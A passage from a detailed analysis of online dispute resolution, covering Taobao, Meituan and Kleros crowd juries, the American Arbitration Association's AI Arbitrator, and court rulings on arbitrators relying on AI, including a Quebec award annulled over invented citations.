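Liu reports that 1.72 million jurors had cast over 100 million votes in 16 million cases, and Kwan and colleagues give similar totals for the end of 2018. These totals come from Taobao and are hard to reconcile, because they imply about six votes per case when even the smaller majority required seven. The study's own data contain about ten votes per case.

Those data cover every transaction dispute the jury decided between June 2016 and February 2018, about 29,000 a month. At that rate, the jury would have decided roughly 2.5 million in seven years. Most of the 16 million were therefore probably other matters, such as sellers' appeals against penalties, although Liu says most were disputes between buyers and sellers.

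After 2018, Taobao moved the jury from its website to its mobile app, and Lin found no clear official explanation for the move. Liu writes that the main site was still using juries widely by 2020 and that Xianyu, the sister site for used goods, now uses them frequently. Neither Lin nor Liu gives a closing date for Taobao's jury or a reason for the shift.

Each Xianyu jury has 17 members, who need a score of at least 650 on Alibaba's credit scale, which runs from 350 to 950. They have 24 hours to vote, and the first side to get nine votes wins. Jurors can see the running tally only after voting. Lin cites a 2018 newspaper report that these juries were settling thousands of disputes a day, more than half of the site's total. Parties have complained that some jurors vote in haste without reading the evidence properly.

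### Whether sellers vote for sellers

Kwan and colleagues tested the sellers' complaint using data on 618,329 disputes, 155,520 jurors and 6.2 million votes. About 80 percent of the jurors were buyers, and by the published counts buyers cast about 85 percent of the votes.

Nobody knows the right answer in these cases, so the study can't count errors. It compares how jurors who were buyers and jurors who were sellers voted in the same case, after adjusting for age, sex, region and experience. Both groups saw the same evidence, and the software had assigned the cases more or less at random, so a consistent gap between their votes probably comes from the jurors rather than the cases.

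Jurors could skip cases, which might have biased the comparison if jurors who were sellers had chosen cases that sellers were likely to win. Taobao's managers said that skipping was rare. Sellers cast 16 percent of the sixth and seventh votes when the first five jurors had all backed the buyer and 15 percent when all five had backed the seller, so there was no sign that sellers picked their cases.

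Within the same case, panelists who were sellers were 4.07 percentage points more likely than those who were buyers to vote for the seller. About 40 percent of all votes went to sellers, so this is a relative difference of roughly 10 percent. The gap was about a third larger when the first three votes were split than when they were unanimous. The study can't show which group was biased, because the neutral verdict could lie anywhere between the two groups' votes.

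Feedback made the bias worse. When jurors logged in, Taobao showed them how their previous cases had ended. Jurors who saw their own side lose more often than they thought it should then favoured it more. When their side's loss rate exceeded what they thought right by a further 20 percentage points, the gap between buyers and sellers widened by about 6 points. The feedback seems to have given jurors a grievance, although an operator might reasonably expect it to correct them.

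### How experience changes the bias

Among jurors with no experience, the gap between buyers and sellers was about 23 points. Kwan and colleagues report that it falls by 95 percent, to 1.3 points, at the median level of experience. That is the median across votes, and the person behind the median vote had decided more than 10,000 cases. The median juror had decided three of the disputes in the data and had about 141 points. On the same formula, the gap at that level is still about 14 points:

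gap = 23.37 − 1.86 × ln(1 + experience points)

Taobao's verdicts were less biased than its typical juror because the most active 10 percent of jurors cast more than 90 percent of the votes. The jury was therefore closer to a small group of very active volunteers than to a cross-section of shoppers. *How Taobao Is Crowdsourcing Justice in Online Shopping Disputes*, an article on Alibaba's own news site, Alizila, describes a 28-year-old office worker who sometimes spent his evenings deciding more than a dozen cases a night.

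The bias also fell as individual jurors gained experience, so the departure of biased jurors doesn't fully explain the decline. Jurors may have learned to judge, or come to understand the other side by reading its evidence. But less biased jurors aren't necessarily more accurate. Experienced jurors also agreed with the majority more often, which Kwan and colleagues take as a sign of better judgment. The agreement could partly be conformity, since jurors whose votes had matched the verdicts were more likely to keep serving.

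### A four-point bias on a panel of thirteen

A small bias in each vote can have a larger effect on the verdict. Suppose 11 buyers and 2 sellers vote on the lamp, which is close to the actual share of votes each group casts. The photographs are unclear, so a neutral juror would be equally likely to back either side. With 13 neutral jurors, the seller would have a 50 percent chance of getting the seven votes needed to win.

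Now suppose that the sellers are neutral but each buyer has only a 46 percent chance of backing the seller. The expected number of votes for the seller falls by less than half a vote:

11 × 0.46 + 2 × 0.50 = 6.06, compared with 13 × 0.50 = 6.5

If the jurors vote independently, the seller's chance of winning falls from 50 to 40 percent. With a larger panel of 26 buyers and 5 sellers, and 16 votes needed to win, it falls to about 35 percent. More votes cancel out random mistakes, but they also make a shared leaning more decisive. If the 13 jurors were complete novices and the buyers accounted for the full 23-point gap, the seller would win only 6 or 7 percent of the time.

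Bias is much less of a risk in clear cases. If only one in five neutral jurors would back the seller, an unbiased panel has less than a 1 percent chance of ruling for the seller, so bias can hardly change the result.

### How the software's choice of jurors changes verdicts

To estimate how often bias changed real verdicts, Kwan and colleagues simulated 500 days of the jury's work, with 1,000 cases a day and jurors who joined, learned and left as they did on Taobao. They then reran the votes twice, first as if every juror were a buyer and then as if every juror were a seller. Assuming that buyers are neutral and sellers biased, bias changed about 0.3 percent of verdicts. Under the reverse assumption, it changed about 2.2 percent, rising to 3.1 percent when the researchers made more of the cases ambiguous.

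The effect is small because most cases were clear and experienced jurors cast most of the votes. Even so, 2.2 percent of the disputes in the data would be more than 13,000 verdicts. The simulation covers only this one kind of bias, so the figure is not an error rate.

The researchers then changed the rules for assigning jurors. The percentages below apply their reported changes to the 2.2 percent baseline, which assumes that all the bias lies with buyers:

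| Rule | Who votes | Verdicts changed by bias |
|---|---|---|
| Seven votes to win | Any available juror | 2.2% |
| Sixteen votes to win | Any available juror | 1.8% |
| Experienced jurors for close cases | If the first five votes split 3–2, only experienced jurors vote after that | 1.3% |
| Close cases to experienced jurors, clear cases to novices | The same, and novices finish the cases that start 5–0 | 1.3% |
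| Novices first | Novices cast the first five votes, and experienced jurors join only if those split 3–2 | 3.3% |
| Twice as many new jurors | Any available juror | 2.5% |

The 16-vote requirement more than doubled the number of people on a case but achieved little. Experienced jurors respond fastest, so a larger panel has to wait for people who know less. In the seven-vote period, jurors who cast the first vote had about 243,000 experience points on average, and those who cast the thirteenth had about 76,000. Doubling recruitment made the bias worse because new jurors are very active at first and take places from experienced ones.

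"Novices first", which saves experienced jurors for the hard cases, increased the effect of bias by more than half. This is probably because five novices with the same leaning often agree, and when they do, the case never reaches the experienced jurors.

The fourth rule is probably the best for a designer. It reduced the effect of bias by about 40 percent without adding votes, and it still gave novices cases to learn from. The reduction came from sending the close cases to different people, not from making anyone less biased. A careless choice of rule could just as easily have made the verdicts worse.

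### Meituan's juries and what sways a juror

Meituan, a Chinese food delivery company, uses juries of users for disputes over reviews. According to Sixth Tone's *Eat, Click, Judge*, a restaurant that thinks a bad review is unfair can appeal, and users vote on whether the review will appear on the restaurant's page. One popular case involved a buyer who got sliced carrots in a dish after asking for none.

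More than 6 million people have registered as jurors, most of them college students. Jurors must have a verified account, have made a purchase in the past three months and have passed a test of five mock cases. The majority decides the case when more than 11 jurors vote, and the company decides it when there is a tie or fewer than 11 vote.

The jury is useful to Meituan in ways unrelated to accuracy. Chinese law prohibits platforms from removing reviews, and a law professor quoted by Sixth Tone thinks the vote lets Meituan deal with unfair reviews without breaking the law. Juries may also increase sales. Gen Li reported in a talk, summarised in Fudan University's *Lecture of the Department of Information Management and Business Intelligence* (2026), that users of a second-hand marketplace made 19 percent more transactions after becoming jurors than similar users who did not serve. The researchers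 matched the two groups, but volunteers may differ from other users in ways that matching misses.

One Meituan user complained that jurors sometimes seemed to vote on the parties' tone or simply for funny comments. *How Does Evidence Persuade Crowd Jurors?* (Li, Wang and Lu, 2026) investigates this kind of problem using real disputes from a second-hand platform. It distinguishes the substance of the evidence from its surface features and draws on research into confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes. Designers need to know which of these influences jurors' votes. If surface features do, the software could present both sides' evidence in a standard format, but if jurors misjudge the substance, they need training or expert help.

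The amount of evidence doesn't seem to decide cases. *CyberJurors* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers 6,000 online shopping disputes that panels of 17 jurors decided. Buyers submitted more than twice as much evidence as sellers but won only 37.4 percent of the cases. In one dispute over a vacuum cleaner, the seller had a video of it charging normally before the sale, but the buyer won with a video taken on arrival that showed a flashing light and a battery at 2 percent.

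Sellers won 62.6 percent of these cases, compared with about 38 percent on Taobao. Sun and colleagues suggest that professional sellers know the conventions better and have more evidence that jurors can verify. This explanation would be less convincing if the cases came from Xianyu, which also uses panels of 17 but has many private sellers. Either way, the difference is large enough to be a reason not to treat Taobao's results as typical of juries in general.

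Sun and colleagues also built AI jurors to reproduce these verdicts, partly because finding volunteers typically takes several days. The researchers treat the human panel's verdict, including its biases, as the correct answer.

### How Kleros chooses and pays jurors

Kleros, which decides some of Lemon's customer claims, pays its jurors according to how the others vote. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) describes the process. Volunteers join a specialised court and lock up some of Kleros's cryptocurrency as a deposit, called a stake. The software draws jurors at random, but a larger stake gives a better chance of selection. The side with more votes wins. Jurors in the majority earn a reward, and those in the minority lose part of their stake to the majority.

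The losing party can appeal to a larger jury. Nethermind's *Kleros 2.0* explains that the number of jurors, and therefore the cost, grows exponentially with each appeal. If a case began with three jurors and the number doubled each time, the third appeal would need 24. Other people can help pay the fees and receive a reward if their side wins. This could help a party with a strong case and no money, but backers have little reason to fund someone whose case looks weak.

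Larger juries also make it harder to buy a verdict. Kleros acknowledges that an attacker with a minority of the staked currency might occasionally get two of the three seats on a first jury. To keep winning on appeal, the attacker would generally need more than half of the staked currency. Taobao's method gave wealthy users no such advantage, because they could not buy a better chance of selection.

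### Judging the case or guessing the majority

Critics object that Kleros rewards jurors for predicting the majority, whether or not the majority is right. According to an early comment in *Cryptoeconomics in Kleros*, this would work in most cases but might reward "groupthink" in subtle ones. Jurors may feel pressure to predict the majority even without money at stake. A Meituan juror told Sixth Tone that she often felt she was guessing what the majority thought.

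The problem is worst when one side nearly always wins. Kleros' *Uncommon answers* discusses a "lazy strategy" in which jurors always vote for the usual winner. Suppose the company wins 90 percent of claims, and a juror gains $5 for voting with the majority and loses $5 otherwise. A juror who reads nothing and always backs the company earns $4 per case on average (0.9 × $5 − 0.1 × $5). If careful reading raises the juror's rate of agreement to 95 percent, the average rises to $4.50, and few people will study a file for an extra 50 cents.

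Kleros's post discusses paying jurors less for the usual answer. If a correct vote for the company earned only 50 cents, the lazy juror would lose 5 cents per case on average. But a juror who thought the company had a 60 percent chance of winning would expect to lose $1.70 by voting for it and only $1 by voting for the customer, and so would do better to vote against the side that seemed more likely to win.

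Kleros answers the general objection, in Cyberjustice Laboratory's *Kleros*, by arguing that jurors apply rules to evidence, much as judges and arbitrators do, rather than choosing arbitrary answers. If jurors expect each other to read the file, their best prediction of the majority's answer is the one the file supports. Appeals strengthen this argument because payment depends on the final outcome. A juror who disagrees with everyone else in the first round collects all of that round's fees and lost deposits if a later jury reaches the same answer as that juror.

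The reply is convincing for a parcel with no carrier's scan, where an honest reading and a guess about the majority lead to the same vote. It is much weaker for a case like the dormant card, where the rules didn't settle who had to prove the charge, so a juror has to guess how others will read them. Appeals also help less than they seem to in small claims. Nethermind expects that most parties will not appeal, or will appeal only a few times, because of the cost. Without an appeal, the first majority's decision is final, and a lone juror who was right loses part of the stake.

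## Having a human arbitrator review and sign an AI draft

The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator relies on one professional to catch mistakes, rather than on a large jury of shoppers. She receives an AI draft, changes whatever she thinks is wrong and signs the award. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) describes it as the first AI tool that a major arbitration institution has used to generate awards. The association opened it in November 2025 to two-party construction disputes with no live witnesses.

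The American Arbitration Association advertises "100% Human Judgment" on its website, but under its *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), both parties agree to let the AI make "a preliminary decision", which the arbitrator reviews, revises as needed and finalises. How much of the judgment is the arbitrator's own depends largely on what she has read and thought about before she sees the draft.

### From filing to award

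Suppose a subcontractor wants $40,000 for extra drywall. The contract requires a written order for extra work, but he has only text messages from the site manager telling him to go ahead. He argues that the contractor gave up the requirement by approving work this way for months.

The claimant files on the American Arbitration Association (AAA) platform and pays $2,500, which covers the AAA's fees and the arbitrator's pay. The contractor then has 10 business days to agree to the process. If it refuses, the AAA refunds the fee, and a case that already belongs in AAA arbitration moves to the ordinary procedure. The original rules, the AAA's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025), left some doubt about what happened if the contractor never replied, because the timetable for submissions could start once the deadline had passed. Under the February 2026 version, the timetable starts only if the contractor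 has agreed. A contractor that agrees but files nothing can still lose, because the case goes ahead without its submission.

The subcontractor has 10 business days to submit his arguments and evidence, the contractor has 10 to answer, and he has 10 to reply. The AI and the people then take turns, in an order that the American Arbitration Association describes on its website:

| What the AI produces | What the parties can do | What the arbitrator can do |
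|---|---|---|
| Summaries of each side's claims, exhibits and legal sources | Check and correct them | No described role |
| Summary of the whole case, with positions, key issues and a timeline | Comment on it | Read it with the comments |
| Summaries of the key issues for the arbitrator | No described role | Edit them |
| Analysis of the key issues | Nothing, because they never see it | Give feedback |
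| Draft award with brief reasons | Nothing, because they never see it | Approve, edit or rewrite any part |

The award is due five business days after the deadline for the parties' comments. After the arbitrator signs it, either party has 10 business days to ask her to fix clerical, typographical or calculation errors. She can't reconsider the decision itself, even if a party shows her that she misread the contract.

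By the time the arbitrator starts work, the AI has already chosen which facts belong in the timeline and how to word the issues. The wording can change the outcome. For example, a subcontractor who had no written order loses if the issue is whether he had one, but he might win if the issue is whether the contractor gave up its right to require one. The arbitrator can reword the issue, but she first has to realise that something is missing. The rules require her to be diligent but don't tell her to read the original submissions before the AI's version.

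The AI also selects the arbitrator from the AAA's roster. A party can object that she is biased or careless, and the AAA will then replace her. There is no sign that the software favours arbitrators who approve its drafts. Still, an operator that lets software choose its own reviewer should publish how the software chooses.

### What the AI learned from

The AAA built the system with QuantumBlack, the AI division of the consulting firm McKinsey. It trained the system on more than 1,500 construction awards, according to Bloomberg Law's *American Arbitration Association Introduces AI Settlement Tool* (2025), and refined it with expert-labelled examples, according to the AAA's *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025).

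*International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator* (Er, Smiley and colleagues, 2025) gives the views of 12 practitioners. Two of them, Albert Bates and Zachary Torres-Fowler, say the system was trained on the files of about 1,400 documents-only cases from a recent two-year period. This number may differ from the count of awards because it counts case files. They add that awards in such cases are "skeletal" compared with fully reasoned ones. The system therefore had many outcomes to learn from but probably few full explanations, which may be why the AAA needed the experts' examples.

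Another contributor, Daniel Guadalupe, worries that past awards may have favoured homeowners over contractors in home improvement disputes. The concern is reasonable, because the models in *LLMs on Trial* whose sentences were closest to real ones also tended to be more biased. The American Arbitration Association's *Designing AI for Trust in Dispute Resolution* says that the AI Arbitrator retrieves material from defined collections as it works. If those collections include past awards, their outcomes could influence new drafts, as past outcomes did for several models in the audit of retrieved cases.

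The American Arbitration Association (AAA) says it evaluates the system for reliability and bias. A party deciding whether to opt in would learn most from a test against closed cases that the AAA had kept out of training, with separate figures for claims won by owners, contractors and subcontractors. The accounts of the system's training describe construction awards, so a party with a commercial dispute should also ask which commercial cases the system was trained on.

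### Savings claimed before the first award

The American Arbitration Association estimates that the AI Arbitrator cuts the time to resolve a documents-only case by 20 to 25 percent and the cost by 35 percent or more. In October 2025, three weeks before the service launched, it attributed these figures to "early testing", and its website now attributes the same figures to "early results".

The estimates also vary. Practitioners writing for Er and colleagues quoted savings of 20 to 35 percent in time and 30 to 50 percent in cost. The AAA told Bloomberg Government that cases could take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, a cut of 40 to 50 percent if the ends of the two ranges correspond. A cut of 20 to 25 percent would mean cases took roughly 45 to 60 days.

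Even the smaller cut looks hard to achieve under the rules. If everyone uses the full time allowed, the contractor's reply and the three rounds of submissions take 40 business days and the award takes 5. That is nine weeks, not counting the time for comments on the summaries. To finish in 30 to 45 days, the parties would have to file well before their deadlines. The arbitrator has only the last five business days, so faster drafting can't save much time. Tight deadlines for the parties probably would save a lot, and the AAA could impose those without using AI.

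The cost saving is hard to check because the AAA's website doesn't say which costs it covers. If the saving is in the fee, and $2,500 is the price after a reduction of 35 to 45 percent, the ordinary process costs about $3,850 to $4,550. Either fee is too high for a dispute over a $60 lamp. The subcontractor would save about $1,350 to $2,050 on his $40,000 claim, but he might spend more than that on a lawyer to write his submissions.

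### No awards by March 2026

Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the AAA's AI arbitrator had not issued its first award as of March 2026, partly because both sides must agree to use it. A case filed in November or December would normally have finished by then, so few if any can have completed the process. Simson's *Excitement, Tinged With Skepticism, Over AAA's AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that lawyers were excited about the tool but many were reluctant to be the first to use it.

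Once a dispute has begun, the side that owes money has little to gain from a faster decision, so distrust of AI may not be the main reason parties refuse. The contractor in the drywall case keeps the $40,000 until an arbitrator orders it to pay, so it would have good reason to refuse even if it trusted the software completely. Parties are more likely to agree when signing a contract, before either knows who will be the claimant. But disputes under contracts signed after November 2025 will take time to arise, so the early figures are weak evidence of eventual demand.

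The AAA has since expanded the service's scope and its list of arbitrators. Between May and December 2026 it extended the service to commercial disputes, still limited to two-party, documents-only cases. Er and colleagues reported fewer than ten arbitrators in December 2025, and the AAA's website now lists 17. The website doesn't include how many awards they have issued or how often they have changed a draft. The expansion shows that the AAA is confident in the service, but a count of completed cases would be stronger evidence.

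### Asking the parties to check the summaries

The AAA calls the parties "the first level of human oversight", and their review is probably the best feature of the design. The subcontractor knows his file better than any arbitrator will after a few hours. If the AI lists his text messages as "general correspondence", he will notice at once, and with $40,000 at stake he has good reason to complain. The contractor has the opposite interest, so between them they should catch many errors of fact in the summary of the case. They also do this before anyone has made a decision, when corrections are easy to make and nobody has to admit a mistake.

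Checking the summaries should also help people feel heard, because it happens before the decision, unlike the appeals in the loan experiment. That experiment didn't test this kind of checking, though.

But the parties check only whether the AI has described their arguments correctly, which gives them no influence over how much weight it gives those arguments. Suppose the summary accurately says that the subcontractor relies on months of approvals by text message, and the analysis then dismisses the point in one sentence because the contract requires writing. He would object if he saw that sentence, but he sees only the signed award, when it is too late.

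A party without a lawyer is at a particular disadvantage. He can see that a date is wrong, but he may not know about a legal argument he could have made, and an accurate summary of his submission will leave it out too. Confirmation could also make the arbitrator less careful. A summary that both sides have approved looks reliable, so she has less reason to check the original documents for anything that was missed.

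The AAA could fix part of this by showing the parties the analysis of the issues, without its conclusion, and giving them two or three days to point out errors. This would add some delay and invite them to argue the case again, but it is probably worth it in a $40,000 dispute with no appeal. Laurens Wilkes and two colleagues at the law firm Winston & Strawn, writing for Er and colleagues, think withholding the draft is acceptable in simple cases but suggest that complex ones may require disclosing it.

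### Starting from the AI's version

The main objection to this design is that the arbitrator reacts to the AI's reasoning and never has to produce her own. Gorer (2026), in *AI Arbitration*, warns that arbitrators may become reviewers of AI output and may lose independence as they come to rely on it. The concern rests partly on research into automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it enough.

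According to the AAA, the arbitrator edits the key issues and comments on the analysis before any draft exists. Dechert, another law firm, similarly says she considers the summary and the parties' comments, then directs the AI to write the analysis and the award. If she uses these steps, she can redirect the reasoning while it is still easy to change, so it is a little unfair to describe her as starting from a finished draft, as critics sometimes do. But the rules appear to make these steps optional. They allow her to review or direct the AI "as needed", and the only AI document they require her to review is the draft award. An arbitrator who clicked through the earlier stages and read only the draft would apparently comply.

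The AI goes first even at the earlier stages. In the experiments on weighing testimony, that order led to worse judgments when the AI was wrong.

Lisa Richman and Jessica Sabbath, also writing for Er and colleagues, explain why this is hard to change. An arbitrator who relies on the AI without checking the evidence will make more errors, but if she analyses all of it, the AI may not save any time or money. The fee also limits how long she can spend on the evidence. At $500 an hour, the full $2,500 would pay for five hours, and the AAA has to take its own costs out of it.

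In a quicker option between the two, the arbitrator could read the key documents and record a provisional answer to each issue, with one sentence of reasons, before the platform shows her the AI's analysis. In the drywall case, she would read the contract clause and the text messages, which might take half an hour. She would then compare her answers with the AI's and look closely only where they differ. This wouldn't help if both had made the same mistake or if the AI had left out an issue, but her first impression wouldn't come from the AI.

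The parties would struggle to find out whether any of this was happening. They never see the draft, they agree not to call the arbitrator to testify in court, and the AAA decides which case documents are too confidential to release. This also matters for legal challenges. A Canadian court has annulled an award for overreliance on AI, and Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* discusses how hard it is to detect overreliance when there are no obvious errors.

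### What an override rate would count

The platform creates each draft and delivers each award, so the AAA could presumably compare them and publish an override rate with very little effort. That rate would miss some reversals, because the arbitrator can change the outcome before the AI writes the draft. Suppose she reads the analysis of the drywall claim, tells the AI that the text messages are enough, receives a draft in the subcontractor's favour and signs it unchanged. The override rate would not count this case, even though she reversed the AI's conclusion.

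A low rate could therefore mean that arbitrators intervened early or that they didn't intervene at all. The AAA could distinguish the two by separately recording how often arbitrators altered the list of issues, how often their feedback reversed the AI's conclusion on an issue, and how often they changed the outcome in the draft. It should also report how often the parties' comments changed the summary, to show whether commenting has any effect on it.

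Even a carefully measured override rate would be imprecise if it came from few cases. If arbitrators had signed 20 drafts without changing any outcomes, the true rate could still be as high as 14 percent. The AAA could get a better estimate sooner by giving its arbitrators drafts for closed cases, including some with deliberate errors.

### Where other services put the human

JAMS, a competitor of the AAA, keeps AI further from the decision. As of February 2026 it offered AI transcription of hearings and, according to Bloomberg Government, had otherwise issued only guidelines for cases that involve AI systems. A human arbitrator hears the case, decides it and writes the decision. A transcription error can still mislead her, but she attended the hearing and may remember what the witness said.

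The American Arbitration Association's (AAA) Resolution Simulator, by contrast, gives a party a prediction that no arbitrator has checked. The AAA offers it as a way to see how an arbitrator might analyse a dispute. Quinn Emanuel explain that it applies the AI Arbitrator's reasoning to one party's submission and returns a simulated, non-binding outcome. The party then decides whether to settle or continue. An unchecked prediction is sensible for this purpose, provided that the party remembers it is based only on her side of the dispute.

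However, the simulator could help parties tailor their submissions to the AI Arbitrator. Antoine Smiley and Eugenie Rogers, two lawyers at Reed Smith, predicted in the same collection that parties would build imitation models to test their arguments and that those with the best tools would gain an advantage. The AAA's simulator makes such testing easier. A contractor with many disputes could run a submission through it, reword the weak passages, and repeat until the simulated outcome improved. The human arbitrator is the only safeguard against this, and she sees the submission after the software has summarised it. The AAA could limit the number of runs or tell each party how many the other had used.

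Some arbitrators also use AI on their own initiative. Daily Journal's *Reports of My Depth Are Greatly Exaggerated* describes a survey in which 13 percent of arbitrators used AI tools, compared with 31 percent of lawyers in a 2025 survey by the American Bar Association. A customer of the games company Valve accused an AAA arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide their dispute. The AI Arbitrator is clearly better than an arbitrator privately pasting a file into a chatbot, because both parties know about the AI, agree to it and can correct its summaries.

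### Trust among practitioners

In September 2026 the American Arbitration Association announced the results of a survey it had run with Jus Mundi, which sells legal research software. *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026) reports that arbitration professionals who regularly use AI trust it significantly more than those who don't. Both organisations sell AI tools to the people they surveyed, so they benefit from the conclusion in the title.

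The comparison doesn't show that experience builds trust, because people who already trust AI are more likely to use it, and those who tried it and found errors may have stopped. To find out whether experience builds trust, the AAA would have to ask the same people how much they trust AI before and after they had worked with it.

The AAA needs lawyers to trust the AI Arbitrator enough to opt in, but it needs the human arbitrators to trust it less than that, because they are there to find its mistakes. If regular users of AI are the most trusting, then the arbitrators with the most AI experience, who seem the obvious people to recruit, may also be the most inclined to sign its drafts unchanged.

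## What law and courts require of the human decision-maker

At least in principle, the law distinguishes between an arbitrator who signs an AI draft unchanged after studying the file and agreeing with every word, and one who signs it without opening the file. The parties receive the same award either way. In April 2026, a Quebec judge annulled an award because he found that the arbitrator had handed over his decision to AI.

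### A missed deadline in Quebec

Centre de Santé Osman runs a care home for adults. In 2021 it asked the local health authority, now part of Santé Québec, to pay it about 1.2 million Canadian dollars for a period when it had places ready but no residents. The authority refused, and in November 2021 confirmed that its refusal was final.

A national agreement between the government and ARIHQ, the association that represents such homes, governed the dispute. It gave a home 90 days to send written notice of a disagreement. ARIHQ sent the notice in August 2024, almost three years after the refusal. The parties chose Michel Jeanniot as arbitrator from a list of ten names. He heard them for half a day in July 2025 and dismissed the claim a month later because the notice was late.

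Osman and ARIHQ had a serious argument against the deadline, because Quebec law allows three years for a claim of this kind and doesn't let a contract change that period. Jeanniot answered that a negotiated deadline for giving notice is valid, citing an academic article, three court decisions and an earlier arbitral award. In the Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), Justice Martin Sheehan found that none of the five existed. The reference numbers of the court decisions led to unrelated cases.

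### Why the court annulled the award

A Quebec court can't annul an award just because the arbitrator got the law wrong, so Sheehan rejected the argument that the 90-day deadline was contrary to public policy. He also pointed to a real Court of Appeal decision that had upheld a 120-day notice requirement for a contractor. Jeanniot's conclusion was legally defensible, and he could have cited that decision to support it.

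The argument about AI succeeded on a different ground, which is that a court may annul an award if the arbitrator didn't follow the agreed procedure. Santé Québec objected that the law doesn't list the use of AI among the grounds for annulment. Sheehan agreed, but he reasoned as follows:

1. Parties choose an arbitrator for his expertise and experience, so they can expect him to decide the case himself.
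2. Writing reasons is part of deciding, because someone who tries to justify a first impression often discovers that it is wrong.
3. An arbitrator must keep his deliberations secret, so that the award reflects his opinion and nobody else's.
4. An arbitrator who delegates the writing of the reasons therefore departs from the procedure that the parties agreed on.
5. A court should annul the award only if the departure is serious, given its nature and its effect on the integrity of the process and on the award.

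Santé Québec also argued that the court couldn't find that Jeanniot had used AI without an expert witness. Sheehan replied that the applicants only had to show that AI use was more likely than not. The invented sources were the only legal authorities in Jeanniot's own analysis, as he cited other cases only when summarising the parties' positions. Sheehan concluded that Jeanniot had delegated his authority and failed to review the result. He added that a party could reasonably believe that checking the sources would have made Jeanniot reconsider. Sheehan annulled the award and gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator.

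Jeanniot later told the trade publication Global Arbitration Review, quoted in Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI*, that he had written the award himself, then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities, and had not checked what it added. If that is true, the software added citations to a decision he had already made, and "delegated" is too strong a word. Invented citations are good evidence that nobody checked them, but weaker evidence about who made the decision. Sheehan's point about the harm holds either way, because an arbitrator who had looked for the sources would have found that his legal support didn't exist.

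### The help an arbitrator may use

According to Sheehan, arbitrators may still use research assistants, clerks, translators and notes from the parties' lawyers, and may consult colleagues, as long as they remain responsible for the reasons. He saw nothing inherently wrong with a reliable AI tool. He also wrote that an award doesn't automatically fail because it contains a wrong reference or because the arbitrator drafted it with AI. Minimal use, or use on a minor point, could lead to a different result.

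Other authorities set different limits. A Chartered Institute of Arbitrators guideline, quoted in Arbitration Matters' *Québec*, advises arbitrators not to assign AI any legal analysis, research or interpretation of facts that could influence a decision. That would rule out most of what the AAA's AI Arbitrator does. French law allows only a natural person to serve as an arbitrator, so Mayer Brown thinks a French court could annul an award that AI had in effect decided. In England, the losing party must show both an irregularity and that the arbitrator might well have reached a different conclusion without it. The Quebec award might have survived such a challenge, since a real precedent supported a similar result.

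The ruling could still influence courts in many countries. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* describes it as apparently the first by a state court to set aside an AI-drafted award. The ground Sheehan used closely matches grounds in the New York Convention, the treaty under which courts enforce foreign awards, and in UNCITRAL's model law on arbitration.

The law firm Gowling WLG attributes the ruling to the right to be heard, but the applicants had withdrawn their argument based on that right at the hearing. The ruling rests mainly on what the parties had agreed, so it matters whether they consented to AI. Arbitration Matters suggests that parties who agree to let AI make some or all of the decision will have very little scope to challenge the award later.

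That is probably right about the AI's part of the work, but parties who use the AI Arbitrator also agree to a human arbitrator's review. An arbitrator who signed without reading would depart from the agreed procedure, and the losing party could use Sheehan's reasoning to challenge the award.

### LaPaglia v Valve

John LaPaglia, the customer who accused an AAA arbitrator of using ChatGPT, had claimed about $3,270 from the games company Valve for inflated prices. The arbitrator heard his case together with 22 others and ruled for Valve. LaPaglia's lawyer, Morrow (2025), in *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award*, asked a federal court to annul the award on three grounds, one of which was that the arbitrator had outsourced his role to AI. Her evidence for this was circumstantial:

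- The hearing took 10 days and produced a 2,000-page transcript. The arbitrator issued a 29-page award 15 days after the final brief, over Christmas and New Year, on the day he was due to leave for the Galapagos Islands.
- He had told the parties during a break that he had used ChatGPT to write an article about an aviation club.
- The award contained statements that, according to Morrow, appeared nowhere in the record, including one that the children's game platform Roblox had succeeded with horror elements.
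- A law clerk gave ChatGPT the paragraph about Roblox and asked who had written it. ChatGPT answered that the awkward phrasing and repetition suggested AI.

The statements from outside the record are the most useful of these, because a reader can check them against the transcript. ChatGPT's opinion is very weak evidence, because it had no record of how the arbitrator wrote his award, and tired people also write awkward and repetitive paragraphs. According to Esports Legal News (2025), Valve made similar points and suggested that the arbitrator might have used a template or worked through the holidays. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025), a post on a law professors' blog, was also sceptical of the claim, partly because the claim relied on ChatGPT.

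In *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* (2025), the US District Court for the Southern District of California dismissed the petition in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction, so it never reached the question. A federal court can hear a request to annul an award only if the request itself raises a question of federal law, or if the parties come from different states and more than $75,000 is at stake. LaPaglia's original claim relied on federal competition law, but his request to annul the award did not. The award was for zero dollars, the most he had sought in damages was $9,800.16, and he hadn't shown that legal fees would bring the total above $75,000. Valve told the court that a state court in Washington had already confirmed the award.

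Most disputes on ODR platforms are worth far less than the $75,000 threshold for federal diversity jurisdiction, so American law on delegating small cases to AI will probably come from state courts. That law may not develop if the disputes are too small to justify paying a lawyer.

### When the draft contains no mistakes

Both challenges began with something false in the award. In Quebec, anyone with access to a legal database could have checked the citations in minutes. Software that checks every reference before the arbitrator signs will remove this clue, but it will not require her to read anything else.

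Suppose two arbitrators receive the subcontractor's $40,000 claim for extra drywall. One reads the whole file, decides the case herself, and then lets a tool add three citations, one of them false. The other spends four minutes on an AI draft that contains no errors and signs it. The first arbitrator's award is at some risk of annulment. The second arbitrator delegated far more, but the losing party has no evidence of it to show a court. Cases like the one in Quebec therefore give arbitrators a strong reason to check citations, but much less reason to think about the dispute themselves.

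A party with an accurate award can look for other signs, such as a missing argument. LaPaglia said the award in his case left out his separate claim about a defective game. But people forget arguments too, so an omission suggests carelessness without showing whether a person or software was responsible.

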